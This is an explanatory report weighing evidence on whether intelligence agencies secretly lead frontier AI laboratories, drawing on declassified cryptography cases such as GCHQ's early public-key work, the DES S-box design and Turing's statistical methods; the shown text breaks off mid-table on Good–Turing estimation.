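# Intelligence agencies and frontier AI laboratories: what is known about secret capability development

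## What the agencies and the laboratories do, and what a secret lead would mean

Signals intelligence is what a state learns by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The National Security Agency (NSA) does this work for the United States, and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does it for Britain. Both agencies employ mathematicians for cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes and ciphers, and some of their discoveries stayed secret for a long time. For instance, GCHQ discovered public-key encryption some years before academics did. In this method, anyone may know the key that encrypts a message, and only the key that decrypts it is secret.

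The most capable AI systems of the 2020s have come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rather than from intelligence agencies. These companies, which the field calls frontier laboratories, train large models and sell access to them. Given the history, people reasonably ask whether the agencies are ahead again, with AI systems that the laboratories have yet to match. Someone who says "the NSA is ahead" may mean any of several different things, so the question has to be split up before evidence can help answer it.

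### The agencies and their research arms

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. It calls both tasks cryptology and adds that this work "enables computer network operations", which includes hacking. To protect communications, it supplies troops with secure wired and wireless links and produces codes itself. In 2004 the NSA explained the pairing by saying that intelligence gives the country an information advantage over its adversaries, while protection stops others from gaining one over it.

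The two tasks draw on the same knowledge, since someone who knows how ciphers fail is well suited to design one, but they conflict over secrecy. An agency that finds a weakness in a widely used cipher can keep it secret and read other people's messages, or disclose it so that its own side's messages can be protected. GCHQ faces the same choice. Its protective arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, has published guidance for businesses and citizens and helped organisations recover from attacks since 2016.

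The NSA is believed to employ more than 30,000 soldiers and civilians, more than the CIA, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). It is being reorganised. General Joshua Rudd, its director, told staff in September 2026 that he would create five "mission centers", one of them for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the centres will replace the existing directorates, while Infobae said it was unclear whether they would replace the old divisions or overlap with them. Matishak does not mention what will happen to the Research Directorate, the part of the NSA that matters most here, so what follows describes the directorate as it was before the reorganisation.

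The NSA claims in its *Research Overview* to have the largest in-house research organisation in the US intelligence community. It lists five areas of work: the mathematics of codes, data analysis, ways of collecting and exploiting communications, future computing, and cybersecurity. Data analysis includes machine learning, language technology, computer vision and the pairing of people with AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). *Meet the NSA spies shaping the future*, a profile in MIT Technology Review, compared the agency's research directorate to a small technical college with five departments of 100 to 200 people each, or 500 to 1,000 in all. The departments were mathematics, physics, cyber, computer science and electrical engineering.

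Gilbert Herrera, who became head of the directorate in 2021, described its two roles in an interview with The Record, *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech* (2023). His researchers act as the agency's "eyes and ears" on universities and industry, and they guard the agency against technological surprise, partly by building tools for its analysts. Since the agency monitors outside research, it presumably does not assume that it leads in every field.

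The NSA has some of its mathematics done by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs three research centres for it in Princeton, La Jolla (California) and Bowie (Maryland). According to the institute's *About CCC*, the centres do fundamental research for both of the NSA's tasks, and most of their researchers hold doctorates. The Princeton centre opened in 1959 and the La Jolla centre in 1989. Together, these two have more than 70 mathematicians and computer scientists with doctorates, according to the institute's announcement of a new Princeton director, *Wayne Raskind, Begins role as Director of CCR-P*.

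People often confuse the programmes of IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, with secret ones. According to its website, IARPA was founded in 2007 under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies. It pays academics and companies to work on problems that the agencies care about, usually for three to five years, and then gives the agencies the results. It runs no operations. IARPA slides describe a policy of publishing results and data "to the greatest possible extent", and its *About Us* page credits its language-technology programmes with more than 650 publications. A discovery would therefore be hard to hide at IARPA, although an agency can keep secret what it later builds with the results.

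### Classification and compartments

American officials classify a document as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage they expect its disclosure to do. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. To read a document, a person must have clearance at the right level and also need the document for their work. Agencies further restrict their most sensitive sources and methods to compartments, which are named programmes with their own lists of permitted readers. Two colleagues with Top Secret clearances can therefore know nothing of each other's projects. Successes in code-breaking tend to be kept in compartments because an opponent who learns that a cipher has been broken will change it. Former staff remain bound by secrecy and must submit what they write for review before they publish it. Even IARPA's slides about open publication carry a stamp of pre-publication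 approval. So when an official or former official sincerely says that no secret model exists, the statement covers only the compartments that person could enter.

### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Building one still requires the ingredients that Herrera, in The Record, said had come together to produce AI's recent success: enough computing power, enough information, and hardware such as the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many multiplications at once.

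Developers start by gathering data, such as text, computer code and images. They remove junk and duplicates, then cut the text into tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. They also need tens of thousands of chips, wired together in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

Then comes the training run. The model begins as a huge collection of random numbers, the model weights. Software feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, measures the error, and nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this over and over, through trillions of tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, counted in FLOP, and a standard rule of thumb gives it as

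C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The six is made up of about two operations per weight to predict each token and four to work out the corrections. Take an invented model with a trillion weights, all of them in use for every token, and 20 trillion tokens of data. Its training compute is 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years for that. Some 35,000 such chips would finish in a hundred days.

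The model this run produces is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers refine it with examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and long practice on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Finally, they test what it does well and what harm it might help someone do, such as hacking. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model, so most of the leading laboratories guard them closely and sell access to the model over the internet.

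Laboratory staff use new models internally while testing continues, and some models are never released. An agency could therefore be ahead of the best model that customers can buy without being ahead of the best model inside a company. Laboratories also hold back findings. AI companies have privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in today's encryption, according to an NSA warning described in the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

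### Four parts of a lead

Being ahead in AI can mean having better ideas, more computing power, better data, or more skill in applying a tool that others also have. An organisation may lead in one of these and trail badly in the rest.

Ideas are the easiest of the four to hide, because a new training method or attack on a cipher may fit in a few pages and be known to only a handful of people. Agencies have been good at producing cryptographic ideas in the past, and the centres in Princeton and La Jolla exist for that purpose. Computing power is hard to hide because it consists of buildings, chips and electricity that somebody has to make, sell and deliver.

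The agencies' data are unusual. Schneier (2022), in *Interview with the Head of the NSA’s Research Directorate*, quoted Herrera's predecessor, Deborah Frincke, as saying that her data may be the messiest in the world because they are "taken from people who don't want us to have it". Intercepted calls in hundreds of languages would be very valuable for training a system that transcribes speech. They would probably help much less in training a model to prove theorems or write software, so a lead in data need not produce a lead in general capability.

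What a model can achieve also depends on its users' skill, which is easy to overlook. The NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, would get far more out of the same model than a student would, because its members know which systems they want to enter, have the other tools they need, and can tell a working attack from one that is merely plausible. Herrera described sending researchers to sit with the agency's analysts so that the researchers "could feel the pain" and build what the analysts lacked. An agency that does this well could achieve results with an ordinary commercial model that look to outsiders like evidence of a better one.

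### Three claims that need separate evidence

The strongest claim is that an agency has trained a better general model than any laboratory has. This would be true if, for example, the NSA filled a data centre on a military base with 50,000 chips and trained a model there that beat every laboratory model, including unreleased ones, at programming, mathematics and science. A leaked or declassified test result would count strongly in favour of the claim. Large chip orders with no commercial buyer behind them would also support it, though less directly, as would well-known AI researchers who stopped publishing without joining a company. If agency staff went to great trouble to get a company's model for their everyday work, that would count against the claim, because they probably wouldn't do so if they had a better one. Wanting only to test company models would count for little, since an agency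 has to know what its opponents can buy. A small system that transcribes one dialect better than any commercial product would not qualify, because it isn't a general model.

A more modest claim is that an agency has better access to a company's model than other customers do. If a laboratory gave GCHQ a new model three months before its public release, installed it on a network with no connection to the public internet, and removed the training that makes it refuse to help with hacking, GCHQ would be ahead of the public and level with the laboratory. Contracts, company statements and disputes over terms could all confirm such an arrangement, and proof that the agency gets the same version on the same day as everyone else would refute it. The NSA clearly wants access, as *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August. Access can also be taken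 away. Two months earlier, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had reported such a case, involving a model made by Anthropic.

The last claim is that an agency holds an unpublished idea. For example, a mathematician in Princeton might find a training method that reaches a given capability with a fifth of the operations, and the NSA might classify it. The best evidence for such a claim would come late, when outsiders found the method themselves and the agency released its own dated paper. An earlier hint might be conduct that makes sense only if the agency knew something, such as an unexplained change to a published algorithm. Evidence against the claim is very hard to get because outsiders cannot search all of an agency's classified work. They can argue from how many people are now looking for such methods and how long past secrets lasted.

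These claims affect one another, because with that invented method the training run worked out above would need about 7,000 chips for a hundred days instead of 35,000, making it easier to pay for and to conceal. But to turn the method into a model, somebody would still have to collect the data, run the chips and do the refinement. Evidence that an agency had the idea would not show that it had done any of this.

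### What outsiders get to see

The evidence on these claims consists of declassified papers, public tests of algorithms that the agencies designed, leaked documents, official statements, purchases of commercial models, the laboratories' own results in code-breaking, budgets and staff numbers, the physical traces of large computers, and theoretical arguments about whether the history of cryptography should repeat itself. These sources share a bias, because outsiders see only what an agency released, what someone leaked, what the government bought openly, and what was too large to hide. GCHQ acknowledges this in *GCHQ*, a text on the website of Coast and Vale, a sponsored school: "We cannot reveal publicly everything that we do".

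Each kind of evidence is filtered differently. Agencies choose which papers to declassify and when, and may prefer the ones that flatter them. Leakers can take only documents they can access, and those become more outdated with time. Purchases reveal little about an agency's capabilities beyond what it lacked when it bought them.

Finding no trace of a secret is stronger evidence against it when the secret would have been likely to leave one. Suppose an outsider starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that some secret exists, and assume for simplicity that false traces never appear. If the secret would leave a visible trace nine times in ten, and a careful search finds none, the odds fall tenfold to 1 to 40, or about 2%. If it would leave a trace only one time in twenty, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.95, which lowers the probability to about 19%. A training run on the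 scale of the largest commercial ones is presumably closer to the first case, and a few pages of mathematics closer to the second, but the chance of a trace is a guess, and the agencies work to lower it.

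## Declassified discoveries in cryptography

Cryptography has two well-documented cases of the third claim, an unpublished idea. GCHQ had public-key encryption before universities did, and IBM, in consultation with the NSA, kept secret a powerful way of breaking ciphers. Enough papers have been published to date both discoveries fairly closely and to check part of each account without relying on officials' statements.

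### The problem of delivering keys

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages needed the same secret key, and somebody had to get it to them safely. A group of n people needs n(n − 1)/2 keys for every pair to have its own, which is 45 keys for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. According to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), British officers in the late 1960s expected cheap, small radios to put every soldier in constant touch with his officer, and they could not see how to supply all the keys. In 1969 they put the problem to James Ellis of the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the branch of GCHQ that protected British communications.

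In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis recalled that he, like everyone else, had assumed a sender and a recipient must share a secret. Otherwise an eavesdropper would know everything the recipient knows, and it is hard to see how only the recipient could read the message. Ellis changed his mind when he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report. Its unnamed author suggested that the recipient of a phone call play noise onto the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient could subtract the noise he added and hear the caller. The caller and recipient need no shared secret beforehand because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

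Ellis wondered whether ordinary encrypted text could work the same way. In bed one night, he proved in a few minutes that it could, in theory. His report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, treats a cipher machine as an enormous look-up table. The method uses three tables, and the eavesdropper is allowed to have copies of them all.

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table, and sends the entry he finds, x. The entries are in random order, so the only way back from x to k is to search.
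2. The sender looks up x together with the message p in the second table and sends back the entry, z.
3. The recipient looks up z together with k in the third table. Whoever made that table filled it in so that the entry is p.

The eavesdropper sees x and z but has to search for p, and for a message of 100 bits (about 20 letters) that could take 2¹⁰⁰ trials. The second and third tables would need about 2²⁰⁰ entries each, so nobody could build them. Ellis said he had proved only that such a system could exist. He needed a calculation that behaved like the tables, but he did not know enough number theory to find one.

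### Cocks's scheme with small primes

GCHQ's mathematicians searched for a solution for more than three years without success. Clifford Cocks, who had specialised in number theory at Cambridge, joined them in September 1973. His mentor mentioned the puzzle to him about six weeks later, and Cocks told Singh that he solved it in no more than half an hour. He set out the solution in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973. The solution relies on two large primes being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product.

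The recipient picks two primes, P and Q, such that P does not divide Q − 1 and Q does not divide P − 1, for example 7 and 11. He sends their product, N = 77, to the sender, and anyone may see it.

The sender's message is a number smaller than N, say 20. She raises it to the power N and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N, which mathematicians write as "mod N":

20⁷⁷ mod 77 = 48

She can shorten this calculation by squaring 20 repeatedly and keeping only the remainders, which gives 71 for 20⁴, 36 for 20⁸ and 71 for 20⁶⁴. Since 77 = 64 + 8 + 4 + 1, she multiplies 71 × 36 × 71 × 20 and sends the remainder, 48.

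The recipient knows the primes, so he can undo this. He finds a number P′ such that P × P′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by Q − 1. Here P′ is 3, because 7 × 3 = 21. He also finds Q′ such that Q × Q′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by P − 1. That is 5, because 11 × 5 = 55. Then he calculates

48³ mod 11 = 9 and 48⁵ mod 7 = 6

Only one number below 77 leaves 9 when divided by 11 and 6 when divided by 7, and it is 20.

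An eavesdropper who sees 77 and 48 has to factor 77 to do the same. Factoring 77 is easy, but Cocks estimated that the work of factoring a number N grows roughly as the fourth root of N, while the work of the sender and recipient grows only as the square or cube of the number of digits in N. If N has 100 digits, the eavesdropper would need some 10²⁵ steps, while the sender and recipient would need about a million.

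Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found nearly the same scheme in 1977, and it became famous as RSA. In RSA, the recipient publishes two numbers, N and a chosen exponent e, and the sender raises the message to the power e. With e = 13, the message 20 becomes 69, instead of 48 as in Cocks's scheme. Cocks's scheme is the special case in which e equals N. Ellis thought the differences superficial but listed some advantages of RSA. A small e makes encryption faster, and the same operation serves for encrypting and decrypting, which simplifies the equipment. Because the operation is the same, the scheme can also be run backwards to produce a digital signature. The owner of a secret key applies it to a document, and anyone can use the public key to check that the owner did so.

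### Williamson's exchange and its date

Malcolm Williamson, an old school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, distrusted the idea. He spent five hours at home looking for a flaw, against the rules on taking work out of the building, and instead found another method. His note of January 1974, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, describes the method, which takes three transmissions and works like posting a box with two padlocks. The sender raises the message to a secret power, and the recipient raises the result to a secret power of his own. The sender then removes her power, and the recipient removes his to recover the message.

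The method usually credited to Williamson is simpler and lets two people create a shared key without already sharing a secret. For example, they might publicly agree to use powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other secretly picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, and sends the remainder, 5. Each then raises the number he received to the power of his own secret number. Both 5³ and 8⁴ leave a remainder of 4, so they now share a number that neither of them sent. With large enough numbers, nobody knows a practical way for an eavesdropper to work out the key.

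Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published this key exchange in November 1976. The earliest GCHQ paper containing it is Williamson's *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August 1976. Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of it much earlier, and Singh's interviews support this, but GCHQ's documented lead is three months rather than nearly three years. By August, Diffie and Hellman had presented the general idea of public-key encryption at a conference, though not yet a way to do it.

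### What GCHQ did with the discovery

GCHQ did not use the method because, according to Singh, the computers of the time were too slow. Williamson's 1976 paper makes this explanation only partly convincing. In it, he estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key, enough for 28 keys of the length American banks were about to adopt. Purpose-built hardware would be much faster, and he concluded that existing technology was sufficient.

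Williamson was more worried about the theory. He had no proof that the method was secure and admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He also regretted lacking the background to follow open research on how hard such calculations are. Secrecy made these doubts harder to resolve. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, pointed out that an academic in the same position could have asked the best people in the world, and Williamson could not.

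Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, offered another explanation, that GCHQ did not feel the need for the method that businesses later felt. Armies distribute keys through the chain of command, he argued, and soldiers seldom need to send secrets to strangers. This explanation has some merit, but he overstated it by saying that the British did not see the method as an answer to the key-management problem. Ellis's 1970 report opens with that problem and describes setting keys at a distance as a "very profitable use".

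Schneier's claim about digital signatures is better supported, since the released papers do not develop them. Outsiders saw their value quickly. Campbell spoke to a leading American designer of arms-control verification equipment, who had first heard of the idea in *Scientific American*. He worked on the security of a close ally, but GCHQ's secret discovery had given him no head start. By 1986, RSA was running inside American monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

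GCHQ also did not pursue the commercial value of its discovery. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted to publish the British work to block it, but his managers overruled him. Diffie later told Wayner (1997), in *NY Times on history of public key crypto*, that Ellis had said to him in the early 1980s, "You did much more with this than we did." In his classified memo on their meeting, Ellis reported disclosing almost nothing, though he was unlikely to admit an indiscretion to his superiors. Whether or not Ellis made the remark, Diffie and other public researchers did do much more with the discovery than GCHQ.

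### Whether the claim was true

GCHQ put Ellis's history on the web in December 1997, a few weeks after he died. Gutmann (1997) told a mailing list of cryptographers about it on 16 December in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, and Cocks spoke about the work at a conference two days later. The reports from the 1970s were also online by early February 1998, as Gutmann (1998) noted in *Early-70's PKC papers available online*.

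These were web pages, however, not scans of the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Without the originals, nobody could rule out that someone had changed the dates or the wording. CESG replied that it had not edited the papers, but more than a year later it still would not supply copies of the originals. Diffie, who had more to lose from the claim than almost anyone, nevertheless accepted it.

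Field's complaint was reasonable at the time, but NSA documents have since answered most of it. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, describes an internal memo of 15 October 1976 that mentions a Top Secret paper Williamson wrote about the method in 1974. The memo was titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret" because Diffie and Hellman had just published the idea. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) points to a secret NSA review from 1986 that cites all three British mathematicians, eleven years before the disclosure. The NSA is a close partner of GCHQ, so its documents are not fully independent evidence, but a forgery would have had to extend to both agencies' files. A scan of Ellis's 1970 report, with its SECRET markings, is now public too.

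The contents of the papers are also evidence against tampering. Anyone altering them to improve the record would presumably have removed Williamson's doubts about the whole theory and backdated his key exchange to 1974.

The NSA's claim to the discovery is much weaker. Admiral Bobby Inman, when he was its director, said that the agency had found public-key methods in the early 1970s and classified them. Campbell found that nobody had substantiated this, and suspected that Inman might have had the British work in mind. The historian David Kahn told Wayner that he had asked the NSA to declassify its papers, and that an employee had replied that "the guys who did this" did not want to be interviewed. The reply suggests that NSA staff had done some relevant work, but doesn't show what it was. In 1979 an NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, wrote in an internal journal about ideas that had formerly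 been known, "as we suppose", only to the agency. His remark is equally consistent with the NSA inventing the method or hearing about it from GCHQ.

### The Data Encryption Standard and its tables

The second case began with a bank that wanted to protect messages to and from its cash machines. In about 1974 a team at IBM designed a cipher for this, with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the American government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits them into two halves and puts them through sixteen rounds. Each round combines one half with bits of the key and passes the result through eight tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The output is then used to alter the other half. The S-boxes matter most because everything else in the cipher is linear. Without them, an attacker could find the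 key by solving simple equations.

IBM published the S-boxes but not the reasons for choosing those particular numbers. People wondered whether the numbers hid a "trap door", a weakness that would let the NSA read what everyone else believed to be safe. They also complained that the key was too short. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every possible key in about a day.

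For more than a decade, outsiders did not know why the designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) had chosen the numbers in its substitution tables, called S-boxes. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir then discovered differential cryptanalysis, which breaks ciphers by tracking how differences between messages change during encryption. They began this work in 1988. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and their own papers soon followed. Their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) reports that Don Coppersmith, one of the DES designers at IBM, told them his team had known of the attack in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it.

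### How a difference gets through a table

The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way. The difference between two strings of bits has a 1 wherever they disagree and a 0 wherever they agree, so 000 and 101 have the difference 101. Combining a message with a key flips the message's bits wherever the key has a 1. The same key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them does not change. Even without the key, the attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to the table.

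Here is an invented table that turns three bits into two. The rows show every pair of inputs with the difference 101.

| First input → output | Second input → output | Difference between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 000 → 00 | 101 → 10 | 10 |
| 001 → 11 | 100 → 01 | 10 |
| 010 → 01 | 111 → 11 | 10 |
| 011 → 10 | 110 → 11 | 01 |

Three out of four pairs produce the output difference 10, so the attacker can guess 10 and then guess what difference it will lead to in the next round.

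The exceptions are also useful. Suppose the key is 011 and the attacker encrypts 000 and 101. The key turns them into 011 and 110, the pair in the last row, and the outputs differ by 01. No other row gives 01, so the attacker knows that 000 entered the table as 011 or 110. The key must be one of those two values, so a single pair of messages has eliminated six of the eight possible keys.

In a full cipher the attacker sees only the final output, so a whole chain of predictions has to be right, and their probabilities multiply. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) explained how IBM had used this. One rule said that for any nonzero input difference to an S-box, no output difference could come from more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs, so each prediction had at most a one in four chance of being right. Other rules made differences soon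 spread to several S-boxes, so the attacker had to get many predictions right at once.

The best route left to an attacker runs through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. It works with probability

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192

or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found ways to skip some rounds at the beginning and end, so the chain has to hold for twelve rounds, which means winning that bet six times. The chance is about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and that is roughly the number of messages their attack needs. The attacker would have to persuade the owner of the key to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of text of the attacker's choosing. DES held up very well against an attack that the public would not hear of for another sixteen years.

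### Coppersmith's account

Coppersmith wrote that IBM had called the method the "T attack". By his account, the team's design rules, whose secrecy had raised suspicions of a weakness, strengthened the cipher against this attack. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

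He was defending his own work, but Biham and Shamir's experiments support his account. With random S-boxes, the cipher became very easy to break. Just reordering the existing S-boxes could cut the number of messages needed from 2⁴⁷ to about 2³⁸. S-boxes chosen without knowledge of the attack are unlikely to have resisted it so much better than the alternatives. An unpublished idea can leave this kind of evidence in a published algorithm, and outsiders could have found it at any time after 1977 if they had known what to test for.

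Coppersmith does not say whether the NSA knew the attack before IBM did, so the case may not show an agency ahead of industry. It certainly shows a company and an agency keeping a secret together, which is relevant when companies hold most of the talent. Coppersmith also refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known. Good S-boxes do not make up for the short key, which was always easier to attack.

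### The attack that the design did not anticipate

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed a different attack, linear cryptanalysis. It looks for simple equations between a table's input and output bits that hold noticeably more or less than half the time. The invented table above is very weak against this attack because one such equation holds for all eight inputs. The number of 1s in the two output bits and the number in the first two input bits are always both odd or both even. An attacker who knows one message and the matching output can therefore tell whether the first two bits of the key are the same or different. In the example they are different, so the key is 011, not 110.

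The S-boxes in DES have only small biases, but these add up when the attacker has enough text. Matsui's attack needed less text than differential cryptanalysis, and it worked with any text whose contents the attacker knew. IBM had a rule that no single output bit should be close to a linear function of the input bits. Coppersmith said that a stronger rule, covering combinations of output bits, would have protected better, and that as far as he remembered IBM had not used it.

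This probably means that the IBM team did not know of linear cryptanalysis. It is weaker evidence about what the NSA knew. The agency may also have been unaware of the attack, may have kept it secret for its own use, or may have thought it unimportant, since Coppersmith considered even Matsui's attack much harder to carry out than trying every key. The first explanation seems most likely to me if the NSA wanted DES to be strong, but the sceptics disputed that assumption.

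### How long the leads lasted

The table gives each discovery's lead time, the number of years between the secret finding and its independent publication. It includes two ideas that outsiders seem to have had first.

| Idea | Known in secret | Published openly | Lead time | Secret disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 1997 |
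| A working scheme based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | 1997 |
| A scheme based on powers in a finite field | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months | 1997 |
| The two-message key exchange, as written down | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | about 16 years | by 1993 |
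| Public-key encryption based on the knapsack problem | no | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | none | – |
| Linear cryptanalysis | no evidence | Matsui, 1993 | none known | – |

The knapsack scheme, which hides a message in a sum of chosen numbers and later proved weak, is included because Ellis admitted that nobody in the secret world had anticipated it. Because such admissions are rare, an average taken from declassified cases will overstate how far secret work was ahead of public research.

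Agencies have reasons to publish their successes, but no comparable reason to announce that their mathematicians spent five years on a problem and then learned the solution from a journal. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis, told Singh that GCHQ had considered disclosing the public-key work in 1984, when it wanted to win the confidence of new customers and counter the view that government did everything badly. It dropped the plan amid the uproar over *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoirs. When GCHQ did disclose the work, a spokesman credited the new government's drive for openness. In 2016 GCHQ's director released two of Ellis's papers to accompany a speech on encryption at MIT. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* suggested that the release was perhaps meant to reaffirm the agency's credentials.

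Suppose an agency works on twenty problems. It solves five of them four years before anyone else, and outsiders solve the other fifteen first or at the same time. If those fifteen count as zero, the agency's average lead is one year. Someone who sees only the five declassified successes will calculate an average lead of four years.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because it cannot include a discovery that nobody outside has yet made, however old it is. Ellis wrote that agencies normally release such secrets only once they have nothing more to gain from keeping them, which in both of these cases meant after outsiders had found the same thing. The declassified cases therefore exaggerate the typical lead, but they cannot set an upper limit on the longest one.

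## Code-breaking statistics that entered machine learning

Code-breakers infer the key that produced a scrambled text, much as machine-learning systems infer the pattern behind data. Because the problems are similar, machine learning later drew on several methods that code-breakers had invented or developed. The people behind these methods published most of the mathematics within about a dozen years, but could not publish what they had used it for. GCHQ's discoverers of public-key encryption, by contrast, had to stay silent for decades.

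### Turing's units of evidence

In 1940 Alan Turing was at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of GCHQ's predecessor, working on the Enigma machine that the German navy used to encrypt its messages. Each clue favoured the right machine setting only slightly, so he needed a way to combine many clues by hand.

His method starts from odds. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence, Bayes' theorem gives

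odds of H after seeing E = odds before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Turing took its logarithm so that his staff could add scores instead of multiplying ratios. A logarithm to base 10 gives the weight of evidence in bans, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban:

weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them. Staff recorded the scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, which gave the unit its name, according to Turing's statistical assistant (Good, 1979, in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*).

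For newcomers to code-breaking, Turing, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset in 2015), took the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The statistics were made up. One man in five dies this way, so the odds start at 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The man died in bed, as do two-thirds of heart-failure victims but only a quarter of other men. That ratio is 8/3, worth 4.3 decibans. His father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his having a bedroom on the ground floor adds 10. The total is

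−6 + 4.3 + 3.8 + 10 = 12.1 decibans

or odds of about 16 to 1 that it was heart failure. Adding the scores is correct only if the clues are independent once the cause of death is known. Turing assumed the same of letters in a cipher, and called this "not quite correct" but useful. Simple spam filters make the same assumption when they add up a score for each word in an email.

At Bletchley Park, one use of these scores was to test whether two messages had started from related machine settings. A code-breaker slid one message along beneath the other and counted the places where the letters matched. Unrelated text matches at about one place in 26. If the settings coincided, the rate rose to one in 17, because German naval text used some letters more than others and the machine scrambled equal letters in the same way. A match is therefore worth 10 × log₁₀(26/17), or 1.85 decibans, and a mismatch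 counts against the hypothesis by 0.093. If 12 letters match in an overlap of 200, the score is

12 × 1.85 − 188 × 0.093 = 4.7 decibans

which only triples the odds. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, there could be 50 alignments to try, and the Germans limited messages to 200 letters. If one of the 50 is right, it starts at odds of 1 to 49, or −17 decibans, so counting single letters was hopeless. Turing gave extra points for runs of matching letters, since a common word in the same place in both messages produces a run far more often than chance does. Good later proposed rounding the scores to the nearest half-deciban. Most of them became single digits, and the work took half as long.

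Good described weight of evidence in a 1950 book, crediting Turing. Banbury was still a sensitive subject, so he explained the unit by comparing it to the decibel. GCHQ did not release Turing's own paper until 2012, but similar ideas had been published decades earlier. Harold Jeffreys had published the theorem about likelihood ratios in 1939, and the philosopher Charles Peirce had used their logarithm, under the name "weight of evidence", in 1878. Turing also had a procedure for gathering evidence until the score was high enough to decide. Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently invented the same procedure for other wartime work, and both had published it by 1946.

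### Estimating the chance of something new

The German navy further protected the settings of each message. An operator picked a group of three letters from a book and disguised it with one of nine tables, and Bletchley Park had to work out which table was in use that day. Operators favoured some groups, such as those at the tops of pages, so the right table was the one that turned the disguised groups back into popular choices. The code-breakers therefore needed to know how likely each group was, but most of the 17,576 possible groups had appeared rarely or never in the messages intercepted so far.

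The obvious estimate for something seen r times in a sample of N is r/N. It gives zero to anything not yet seen, and it is usually too high for things seen once. Turing's estimate also uses nᵣ, the number of different items that have appeared exactly r times:

probability of an item seen r times ≈ (r + 1)/N × nᵣ₊₁/nᵣ

The sentence "The dog saw the cat and the dog saw the bird and then the dog ran home to eat dinner" is a sample of 20 words. *The* appears five times, *dog* three times, *saw* and *and* twice each, and eight other words once each, so n₁ = 8, n₂ = 2 and n₃ = 1.

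| Times seen | Words | Simple estimate for each | Turing's estimate for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, bird, then, ran, home, to, eat, dinner | 1/20 = 5% | 2/20 × 2/8 = 2.5% |
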